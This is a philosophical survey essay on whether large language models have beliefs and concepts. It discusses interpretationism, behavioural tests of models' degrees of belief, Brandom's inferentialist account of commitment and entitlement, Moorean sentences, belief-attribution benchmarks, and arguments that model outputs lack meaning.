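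This view risks ascribing beliefs to almost anything. We could explain a thermometer's reading by saying that it believes the room is warm and wants to tell us. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett's answer is that talk of beliefs must explain a system better than describing it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails this test because we can already explain everything we want to know about it with physics. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks that interpretationism still ascribes too many mental states to machines. Goldstein and Levinstein have the opposite worry about prompts, that a model's behaviour might be too disorganised for beliefs to explain it, which researchers can test.

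In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out what is needed to test an agent's degree of belief against its behaviour. If an agent's preferences can differ in every case, any behaviour counts as rational, because the agent might prefer whatever it does. They therefore assume that its preferences depend only on what it does and on whether a given claim is true. The agent's degree of belief in the claim must then meet two conditions. First, it must contain all the information the agent uses to judge whether the claim is true, so that someone who knew the degree of belief could learn nothing more about the claim's truth from the agent's action. Second, as the degree of belief rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that turn out well if the claim is true. In medical tasks, models' decisions revealed some information missing from the probabilities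 they reported, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

### Inferring a degree of belief from choices

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turn these conditions into a test of whether a model's answers fit together. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case depended on one unknown fact.

| Domain | What the model received | Unknown fact | One of the decisions |
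|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's profile from a US health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The transcript of a game so far, as one player would see it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Survey experiments | The materials shown to two groups | Whether the first group's average response was higher | Which version to test again |

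The researchers asked the model 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the fact was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point scale, or as a choice between ranges. One asked only for a decision. The other 12 set terms for the decision. Some gave a probability above which the model should act, some offered a bet, and some stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

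The researchers matched these terms mathematically. Consider a bet that wins r points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking on average when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which means that

p > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 9, the bet is worth taking if p is above 10%. The choice is the same under an instruction to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease, or under a statement that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The study used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

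Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number between 0 and 1, z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ > 0.

Here αⱼ reflects how readily the model answers yes to that question, and βⱼ how sharply its answer depends on z. They treated the model's reported probability as a noisy reading of z. Because βⱼ must be positive, a higher degree of belief can only make a yes more likely. Without such limits, one number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would not be evidence about belief.

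Suppose a model accepts a bet that a patient has kidney disease at r = 9 but declines one at r = 4. A perfectly consistent gambler who chose this way would put the probability between 10% and 20%. Real answers are noisier, so the method calculates how well each possible value of z would explain the choices. A simplified example with invented numbers uses only three values, 5%, 15% and 40%, and treats them as equally likely at the start. Let the odds that the model accepts a bet be (r × z/(1 − z))³, which is the formula above with β = 3 and α chosen to match the stated payoffs.

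| Degree of belief, z | Chance of accepting at r = 9 | Chance of declining at r = 4 | Chance of both | Probability of this z after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.096 | 0.991 | 0.095 | 13% |
| 15% | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.592 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.995 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 7% |

The last column shows each chance of both choices divided by the sum of these chances, 0.737. We can now predict a different kind of decision, whether the model will screen the patient when missing a case is 19 times as bad as screening a healthy person. The same formula with r = 19 gives a chance of screening of 0.50, 0.97 or almost 1, depending on z. Weighting these by the last column gives 0.13 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.07 × 1.00, or about 0.91. If missing a case were only twice as bad, the prediction would fall to 0.08. If the model's answers were unrelated to one another, its bets would not help us make either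 prediction.

### How well one number predicts a model's answers

The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The others were Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas on some cases and tested them on new ones. For each new case, they inferred z from the answers to the three likelihood questions and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

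For the highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number, or letting the curves take more flexible shapes, did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model.

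In a harder test, the researchers predicted answers to a kind of question they had left out when estimating the formulas. They used two of the three ways of setting terms to predict answers for the third, or two domains to predict answers for the third, or did both at once. Predictions for the most capable models remained very accurate, accounting for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, while those for weaker models became considerably worse. This is the study's best evidence for belief, because a formula that only summarised habits in answering one type of question would not transfer so well.

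Wording also affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision described in other terms. The strongest models showed little of this effect. The weaker models' answers still rose and fell with a common underlying number, though the models didn't convert it consistently into probabilities and choices, so Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models lack beliefs. In the best models, a single reported probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

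The trend with capability may partly reflect better arithmetic and instruction-following. Every question included an instruction to reason before answering, so a strong model could write down an estimate and apply the stated rule to it. But these skills can't explain the whole trend, because the model also had to arrive at a similar estimate each time it assessed the patient from scratch.

A model's estimates vary partly because its reasoning varies. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, and collected five probability reports after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reports on a given case was due to differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. The model's weights thus seem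 to fix a rough opinion, which the model develops differently in each conversation. This fits the view, which Chalmers also favours, that each conversation should be treated as a separate believer.

### A concept or a stable disposition

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They claim only that ascribing beliefs helps to predict what capable models do. An interpretationist will regard that as most of what must be shown to establish that models have beliefs. Someone who requires consciousness, or an internal representation that meets the four conditions of Herrmann and Levinstein, will want further evidence.

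Even a reader who accepts that z is something like a degree of belief may doubt that it has conceptual content. Someone with the concept of kidney disease can tell it apart from other illnesses and think about it in connection with different patients, treatments and causes. The study asked about only one illness. A model that merely rated how unwell each patient sounded might answer all 16 questions consistently, because older patients with high blood pressure are more likely to have many illnesses. The model would have a stable disposition, and z would predict its answers well, but the results would not show that it was thinking about kidneys.

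A superficialist can reply that the missing evidence is just more behaviour. Researchers could ask about heart disease in the same patients and check whether the two degrees of belief differ where they should. They could also tell the model that a patient's kidney tests are normal and see whether it changes its decision about screening while still expecting heart trouble. Schwitzgebel's conditions already require a believer* to draw conclusions from what it believes* and to respond to evidence. If a model did all this across many subjects, a superficialist would say there was no further fact about whether it had the concept. The drawback of this reply is that there is no definite point at which a disposition becomes conceptual. Schwitzgebel accepts that kind of vagueness about belief and thinks an ascription need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

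## The view that concepts require taking on commitments

Robert Brandom uses the example of a parrot to argue that a creature can respond reliably to things without having concepts of them. In a similar example, a parrot learns to squawk "heron" whenever a heron lands in the pond, and it might make fewer mistakes than most people. But the parrot doesn't conclude from its squawk that there is a bird in the pond, and it has nothing to take back if the heron turns out to be plastic. A superficialist could say that the parrot only needs more dispositions of the right kind. Brandom disagrees because he thinks that having a concept means being bound by standards for its use, and that a description of what a creature tends to do never settles what it ought to do.

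In *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) describes conceptual content as the role that declarative sentences play as premises and conclusions. On his account, for their words to have such roles, speakers must above all make claims and hold one another to them.

### Keeping score on one claim

Ana tells two friends, "There's a heron in the pond." According to Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), she is now committed to that claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that there is a bird in the pond, whether or not she has thought of these consequences. Her friends are entitled to repeat the claim on her authority and to ask her to defend it.

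Ana is entitled to the claim if she has the right to make it. She could show this by saying that she can see the bird clearly, by inferring the claim from others that her friends accept, or by referring them to the ranger who told her. Her commitment also rules out some other claims, so she can't be entitled to say both that there is a heron in the pond and that the pond contains nothing but a plastic decoy. These connections depend on what "heron" and "decoy" mean, not on the sentences' logical form, so philosophers call them material consequence and material incompatibility.

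Each listener keeps track of what Ana is committed to and what she is entitled to. Brandom calls this scorekeeping. Suppose Ben knows nothing special about the pond, while Carla put a decoy there that morning.

| | Ben's score | Carla's score |
|---|---|---|
| Is Ana committed to the claim? | Yes | Yes |
| Is she entitled to it? | Yes, because she has a good view | Yes, because the decoy is convincing |
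| Does the listener accept it too? | Yes | No |
| What the listener will say of Ana | She knows there is a heron | She has a reasonable but false belief |

On Brandom's account, when we say that someone knows something, we attribute a commitment to her, treat her as entitled to it, and take on the same commitment ourselves. Carla won't take on Ana's commitment, so she has to keep track of what Ana is committed to separately from what she herself accepts. She can combine the two in one sentence, as when she tells Ben, "Ana thinks my decoy is a heron."

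If Carla now tells Ana that the bird is plastic, Ana has to answer the challenge or withdraw her claim. If she just repeats it, her friends can treat her as committed to something she is no longer entitled to. The penalty may be only that they stop taking her word about birds. Ana also has to keep score on Carla, or she wouldn't recognise that Carla's claim excludes her own.

### Following a rule and conforming to one

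In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, and thinks he is going on as before. His answers up to 1000 fit the rule "add 2", but they fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" equally well, so we can't tell from them which rule he was following, or whether 1004 is a mistake. Brandom calls the attempt to reduce rules to patterns in behaviour "regularism". He objects that any finite record fits many patterns, so something else has to determine which one the pupil ought to continue.

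A formula in the pupil's head doesn't help, because he would still have to apply it correctly. If that took another formula, he would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. Brandom concludes that rules depend on a social practice in which people treat one another's performances as right or wrong. Writing 1004 is a mistake because the pupil is answerable to a practice of adding in which it counts as one. Critics reply that a community's corrections are also finite and fit more than one rule. Brandom accepts that he can't reduce norms to anything more basic, and says that corrections can themselves be right or wrong.

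Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, applies the argument to computers. He grants that a computer can draw conclusions from premises and detect contradictions. But he argues that these are dispositions, while an inferential role depends on norms that speakers commit themselves to. He also denies that the right internal representation would make a machine a rule-follower, for the same reason that a formula in the pupil's head would not make the pupil one. If he is right, neither a truth probe nor the consistency of a model's bets could show that the model has concepts.

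### The case against models

Wilfrid Sellars used the phrase "the logical space of reasons" for the setting in which people justify what they say. According to Sambrotta (2026), *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models are outside this space. Sambrotta defends and extends the argument in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. On this view, models conform to inferential patterns but don't follow inferential rules, and better performance alone would not change that.

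Much of the argument concerns training. When a small girl calls a goose a heron and her father corrects her, he treats her as having made a claim that she should take back. Developers train a model to predict text and later correct the model using human feedback, but the article holds that it still learns only which words tend to follow others. As Sambrotta puts it, the model masters statistical norms, which differ in kind from norms of inference.

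This argument combines two claims that we should assess separately. The first, that models learn only patterns of words, is doubtful, since Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves but learned to track the board. It also fits poorly with the point about rules, since Wittgenstein and Brandom deny that anything inside a speaker makes her a rule-follower. The second claim is that nobody holds a model to what it says as the father holds his daughter to what she says. This claim is more important because, on Brandom's account, the case against models depends on it.

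If models can't take on commitments, they can't make assertions, and Sambrotta considers what they might be doing instead. They might speak as proxies, as a press officer speaks for a minister. Sambrotta rejects this because usually no identifiable person has taken responsibility for what a chatbot says, although a company whose chatbot quotes prices to customers may be an exception. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are somewhat like small children, who make "proto-assertions" before they fully grasp what asserting involves. Sambrotta replies that making proto-assertions would require a partial sensitivity to norms of inference, which Sambrotta thinks models lack.

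Sambrotta says that a chatbot simulates assertion, and that its users make believe that someone has asserted what they read. He calls the results "degenerate speech acts". They have the form of assertions, but they misfire because no speaker can take on the commitments. A wedding misfires in a similar way if the person conducting it has no authority to marry anyone.

In the 2023 paper, Sambrotta argues that current models can't be held responsible. People influence one another's behaviour through praise, blame, reward and punishment, he says, and a machine that can't suffer or enjoy anything can't appreciate a punishment as a punishment. But earlier in the paper he doubts that understanding language requires any particular conscious experience. If understanding requires responsibility, and responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, then understanding does require consciousness.

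He could avoid this problem by counting a loss of credibility as a penalty, as Brandom does. Ana's friends can stop trusting what she says about birds without causing her any pain. But people can also stop trusting what a model says, so this reply makes it harder to explain why models aren't answerable for what they say.

### The case in favour of models

Brandom calls the ability to understand and use concepts "sapience". He distinguishes it from sentience, the conscious awareness with which animals navigate their surroundings. Many philosophers think that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models, as proposing that sapience can exist without sentience.

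Inferentialism is a natural basis for such a proposal. If the content of "red" consists in its inferential role, someone can grasp much of it by knowing that red things are coloured, that nothing is red and green all over, and that a ripe tomato is usually red. A model can learn many such connections from text. Brandom also counts reporting red things on sight as part of using the word, and a multimodal model can do this too. The model might not feel anything when it processes a picture of a tomato, but on this account content does not depend on feeling.

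Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism explains the meaning of models' words better than its rivals do. Researchers usually explain models with distributional semantics, which defines a word's meaning by the contexts in which it occurs. Arai and Tsugawa object that this explains little about what meaning is. They reject theories that define a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true, because they think truth in a model is relative to its training data. Theories based on speakers' intentions would first require us to decide whether models have intentions. Inferentialism starts from the norms of a public language, so they can stay neutral about what goes on in a model's mind, if it has one.

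They reject truth conditions too quickly. If a model says there is a heron in the pond and the pond contains only a decoy, what it says is false, however it learned the words. Remaining neutral about minds is an advantage, but only if models meet the normative requirements that inferentialism imposes instead.

Arai and Tsugawa look for these norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training reduces the average of

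loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose a user asks whether a heron is a mammal, and people prefer the answer "No, it's a bird" to "Yes". If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the scores towards people's ranking. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

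According to Arai and Tsugawa, this process gives models a normative dimension, and they use it to support a theory on which truth for a model is a matter of consensus. The process resembles the father correcting his daughter in that people's judgments change what the model says. But someone can rank two answers without asking for reasons or treating the model as having said something it must defend. The reward is also a single number, which may be low because an answer is false, rude or too long. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models really use concepts.

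### Mastery or answerability

Both sides could agree completely about how well a model draws inferences and still disagree about whether mastering the inferential roles of her words is enough for a speaker to have the concepts, or whether she must also be answerable to others for what she says. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton observes that models usually fail to qualify as language users when philosophers treat requirements like Brandom's as part of what it is to use language, but he argues that philosophers need not treat them that way.

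Fenoglio (2026) clearly states the demand for answerability in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that when a person talks to a model, only the person judges what is correct, bears responsibility, and decides what standing the model's words have. Undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge a speaker, penalise her and withdraw her entitlements. He says that no behavioural evidence can show that a system occupies such a position, and that more capable models are no closer to it. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine this position.

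On this view, understanding a concept is like holding an office. A woman may be excellent at bookkeeping without being the treasurer of her chess club, and no test of her bookkeeping would show whether she is. This explains why Fenoglio thinks behavioural tests are irrelevant. However, it also suggests an objection, because the woman understands accounts without being treasurer. Fenoglio needs a reason to think that understanding a concept is more like being treasurer than like being good at bookkeeping.

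The argument about rules could supply that reason. According to this argument, nothing determines which rule a speaker has mastered unless there is a practice of correction. But a model uses words that already have rules, because English speakers maintain them, and those speakers can say whether the model has used "heron" correctly. A defender of mastery will say that this is enough. An opponent will reply that a thermometer's reading can also be wrong by our standards, and nobody thinks the thermometer understands temperature.

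So it can't be enough that people can assess what a system produces. A more promising requirement is that the system itself takes part in the assessment. It would have to recognise what an assertion commits someone to, attribute to others claims that it rejects, and withdraw its own claims when they become untenable. Experiments can test these abilities, even if they can't show that the system occupies Fenoglio's position.

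### Claims of the form "p, but I don't believe p"

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. The absurdity comes from asserting them together. In Brandom's terms, the speaker takes on a commitment and disowns it in the same sentence. A listener who keeps score of what speakers commit themselves to should notice this, and should also notice that someone who merely reads the first half aloud has not taken on that commitment.

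Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models notice these things. They used four Qwen3.5 models, four K2-Horizon models, three Gemma 4 models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. From 200 simple claims such as "The side gate is closed" they made three kinds of sentence: a Moorean one ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a sensible one ending in "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending in "but it isn't". The models read that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and answered whether it made sense. All the models except Haiku with reasoning accepted the sensible sentences most often, then the Moorean ones, then the contradictions. People show the same order.

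The models might simply have memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To check this, the researchers reworded the second half or inserted other claims between the two halves. None of the four model families accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals. The researchers then put the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks students to read out the line on their worksheets and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

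| What Robin says in the classroom | Rise in acceptance with reasoning | Rise in acceptance without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, with the first half read aloud | 53 points | 40 points |
| The sensible sentence | 6 points | 15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet | −4 points | 10 points |

The models therefore treated asserting a claim differently from reading it aloud, and the classroom setting did not make them much more tolerant of odd sentences in general. This is good evidence that they can detect when a speaker has taken on a commitment.

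Zheng and colleagues also investigated how the models produced these judgments. They used a theory from linguistics, the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener interprets a sentence by working out which situations would lead a speaker to say it. Four possible situations show that considering only whether the Moorean sentence is true gives the wrong predictions.

| Robin's situation | Is the Moorean sentence true? | Could she sensibly say it? |
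|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has checked and believes it | No | No |
| The gate is closed, but she has no evidence and no opinion | Yes | No |
| The gate is closed and her evidence shows it, but she believes it is open | Yes | Yes |
| The gate is open and she knows it, but she has to read out "The gate is closed" | No | Yes |

The researchers therefore added rules about what a speaker may say. In their model, the probability that she says u in situation s is proportional to

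A(s, u) / N(u),

where A is 1 if the rules allow her to say u and 0 if they don't, and N(u) is the number of situations in which u is literally true. Dividing by N(u) favours more informative sentences. In the last situation she may say either "The gate is closed", which is true in three of the four situations, or the Moorean sentence, which is true in two. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the first 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time. A listener then considers only the situations in which such a speaker could have said what she did.

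The researchers compared two rules for assertion. Under the first, you may assert only what you have justification for, and under the second, only what you believe. The rules give different results when Robin's evidence shows that the gate is closed but she believes it is open. Under the justification rule, she may say the Moorean sentence because she has evidence for its first half. Under the belief rule, she may not say it, but she may say that the gate is open, despite her evidence.

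To see which rule the models follow, Zheng and colleagues used 50 of the claims and 12 situations drawn from the models' own suggestions. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. The ratings from the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models fit the belief rule best, while those from K2 with reasoning fit both rules equally well. In Brandom's terms, most models rated Robin as likely to say what she was committed to, even when her evidence didn't entitle her to it. But the question was what she was likely to say, and real people often make claims they aren't entitled to. The ratings may be good predictions of human behaviour, so they don't show that the models confuse commitment with entitlement.

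The models then did the reverse task and rated how likely each situation was, given that Robin had said a particular sentence. These ratings often didn't match the earlier ones, as they should have if the models had reasoned about a speaker. Of the situations in which they had ruled out the Moorean sentence, models without reasoning still treated 2% to 34% as possible explanations for it, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%. Only three models without reasoning and one with reasoning were consistent in all 12 situations.

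The researchers counted a sentence as ruled out if a model rated it below a cut-off they set for that model, which may explain part of this mismatch. Suppose a model gives a 3% chance that Robin would say the Moorean sentence in one situation and no chance that she would say it in any other. The sentence counts as ruled out everywhere, but a listener who hears it should still conclude that she is in that one situation. However, this can't easily explain why reasoning made the mismatch so much worse.

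The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation. Zheng and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, label the steps in 1,741 pieces of reasoning. When the sentence appeared without context, the models rejected it in 70% of cases by naming Moore's paradox or stating the rule that asserting something implies believing it. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reveal how a model actually reached its answer, which is a problem for any attempt to assess its reasons.

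This conclusion counts somewhat against mastery, since Brandom regards grasping a concept as a practical skill, and someone can recite a rule without being able to use it. But a philosophy student would probably mention Moore's paradox too, and we wouldn't infer that she lacked a practical grasp of assertion. The classroom test shows that the models applied the rule selectively. A better test of mastery would involve commitments that aren't the subject of famous papers, such as those someone takes on by guessing or promising.

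### Attributing a belief without correcting it

Carla knows that there is no heron in the pond, but she has to keep track of Ana's belief that there is one. If she confused her own view with Ana's, she couldn't say what they disagreed about. *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025), by Suzgun and colleagues, introduced a benchmark called KaBLE that tests this ability, among others. In one of its tasks, a user says "I believe that X" and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always "yes", but even capable models wrongly answered "no" more often when X was false than when it was true.

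Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with 18 different expressions, such as "I suppose that" and "I was told that". They tested ten models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on 500 true and 500 false statements. Averaged over the models, accuracy with "believe" was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap was 49 points for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember".

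The result for "vaguely remember" is less damaging than it seems, because most philosophers hold that someone can only remember what really happened. If X is false, the model therefore has some reason to deny that the user remembers it. This reason doesn't apply to "believe" or "am certain", because people are often certain of things that are false.

For "seriously doubt", the gap was 14.7 points in the other direction. We would expect this if the models were assessing X instead of reporting the user's attitude. A model that assesses X will tend to say yes when X is false, because false statements deserve doubt, and no when X is true, even if the user doubts it. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In a sample labelled by another model, 42.9% of the pieces of reasoning mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, only 25.1% of the pieces that did this led to the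 correct answer, compared with 75.8% of the rest.

Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the ten models' average accuracy on false statements.

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose and am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
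| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

They conclude that the models can report the user's beliefs but confuse this task with fact-checking. In the pond example, this would mean that a model can keep Ana's score but often reports its own. This seems broadly right, but "yes" was the correct answer to every question, so a model could also get more answers right by agreeing more readily. A test that mixed these questions with "Do I not believe that X?" would distinguish between these explanations.

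In another experiment, Nguyen and Salim reduced the models' attention to X while they were answering. This should reduce the errors if fact-checking causes them. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on this task rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. When the question was whether X was true, accuracy barely changed, from 80.7% to 79.6%, so the model had not just become more inclined to say yes. But Qwen 3.5 9B improved by less than one percentage point, and the effects in the other eight models were smaller, mixed or absent.

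These models are all fairly small or old, and Nguyen and Salim didn't test any closed frontier models. Each of their questions also took a single turn, whereas Carla would have to keep Ana's score for the whole afternoon. The errors nevertheless complicate Fenoglio's claim that humans do all the assessing. The models assessed the users' claims without being asked, so readily that they lost track of what the users had said. Fenoglio could reply that such an assessment has no standing until a person accepts it.

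Neither of these studies asked a model to answer for a claim it had made. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried this with a single answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested them by having the model restate its position in more strongly moral terms and by asking it to suppose that researchers had found evidence against one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but in Muhammad's judgment it did not clearly withdraw what it had said. A single answer can't show how common this is. A defender of mastery would take a clear withdrawal as evidence that a model has the concepts it uses, but Fenoglio would still ask who was holding the model to its commitments.

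## The view that language models have no beliefs or concepts

Sambrotta and Fenoglio argue that models lack concepts because nobody can hold a model to what it says. Other sceptics reach similar conclusions from claims about what gives words their meaning, what training selects for, or how thinking is connected to rationality. Since these arguments don't depend on one another, anyone who thinks models have beliefs or concepts has to answer all of them.

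### The argument from meaning

When a model writes "A grey heron is standing in shallow water", most people assume that the sentence means what it would mean if a person had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it means nothing:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs about what they mean.
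2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
3. So the words that language models produce have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to show that intentions matter. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, so they naturally take her to be talking about it. But what she said seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages. The intentions can be simple. Sita intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat", and a child can meet this condition without having the concept of meaning.

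Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is about a model's words and leaves open whether the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who knows no French could sound out French sentences, and she would still have beliefs, whatever we say about the sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models lack the relevant intentions matters more here, because they defend it partly by arguing that models cannot acquire concepts from their training data.

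Proponents of this view give several reasons. A model's tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning. The letters "bat" receive the same code whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it seems to record that its vectors stand for language. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there, whereas a model, on their account, has stored only which tokens tend to follow which.

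The point about "bat" is weak, because only the network's starting vector is the same in both cases. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that attention then adjusts each word's vector to the words around it. There is also evidence of something like the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced a model's representation of "spider" with one of "ant", the model changed its answer about the number of legs. An internal representation explained what the model said, which is roughly how Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention. They could reply that this state represents the word "spider" and not the animal. Their argument would then depend on whether a network that learns from text can represent anything other than words.

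### Borrowed meaning

Another reply is that models have no intentions but don't need them to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose example Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, imagine that Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She can refer to Peano because she got his name from people who use it for him, and models got their words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's case of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He isn't talking about the emperor when he uses the name, so a speaker must at least intend to use a name as others do.

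Grindrod tries to do without even this intention. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the thing named and can add information about it, from its consumers, who rely on what the producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. Evans thought that consumers must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition. He also draws on Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word's meaning depends on the function that has kept people using it. This function helps explain why a model writes "heron", because the model learned from a long record of people using the word for that purpose. It does not help explain why an ant happens to trace "heron" in the sand.

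This leaves the problem of what makes an ambiguous word like "bat" refer to the animal if no intention does. Grindrod mentions a proposal that the rest of the conversation can determine what a word referred to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing determines it, and that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, we take it to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be useless to us.

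Grindrod's account seems more plausible for words, since we don't usually feel we are pretending when we read a train timetable that a computer has compiled. However, it does little to show that models have beliefs. Grindrod doubts that models meet the conditions for mental content, but thinks their words can be meaningful anyway. If he is right, the heron sentence could be meaningful and true without the model having any concept of a heron.

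Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that following the rules for "and" does not give a model even the logical concept of conjunction. A model that follows these rules accepts "A and B" when it accepts both parts, and accepts each part when it accepts the whole. They point out that an electronic AND-gate, which switches on only when both of its inputs are on, has the same structure. In their view, the pattern amounts to the concept of conjunction only if A and B are already claims. This is a good objection to the idea that a system could have the concept "and" in isolation. It is less effective against Brandom, who thinks that sentences get their content together, from a network of inferences that also includes reports of what speakers see.

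### The argument from function

Even if a model has internal representations, they may not be about herons. A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. A system's internal states represent only what it needs to represent in order to perform its function.
2. The function of a pure language model is to predict text.
3. To predict text, a system needs to represent only text.
4. So a pure language model represents only text, and any beliefs it has are about text.

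Patrick Butlin argued in roughly this way about GPT-3 in 2021, although Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his position. GPT-3 might correctly answer "Richard I" when asked who was king of England immediately before John. Butlin thought it was more likely to represent sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" as common than to represent the fact that John succeeded Richard, partly because we would expect such a model to repeat popular misconceptions. He also thought it didn't matter that people use GPT-3 to answer questions, because this use didn't shape the model.

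Butlin left open the possibility that other machines could have concepts. He contrasted GPT-3 with a medical chatbot whose function is to diagnose patients. Such a chatbot would probably need to represent rashes and swellings, even if it received only text. It would also need to combine these representations freely, for example to distinguish a swollen ankle and a red rash from a red ankle and a swollen rash, so it could satisfy the generality constraint.

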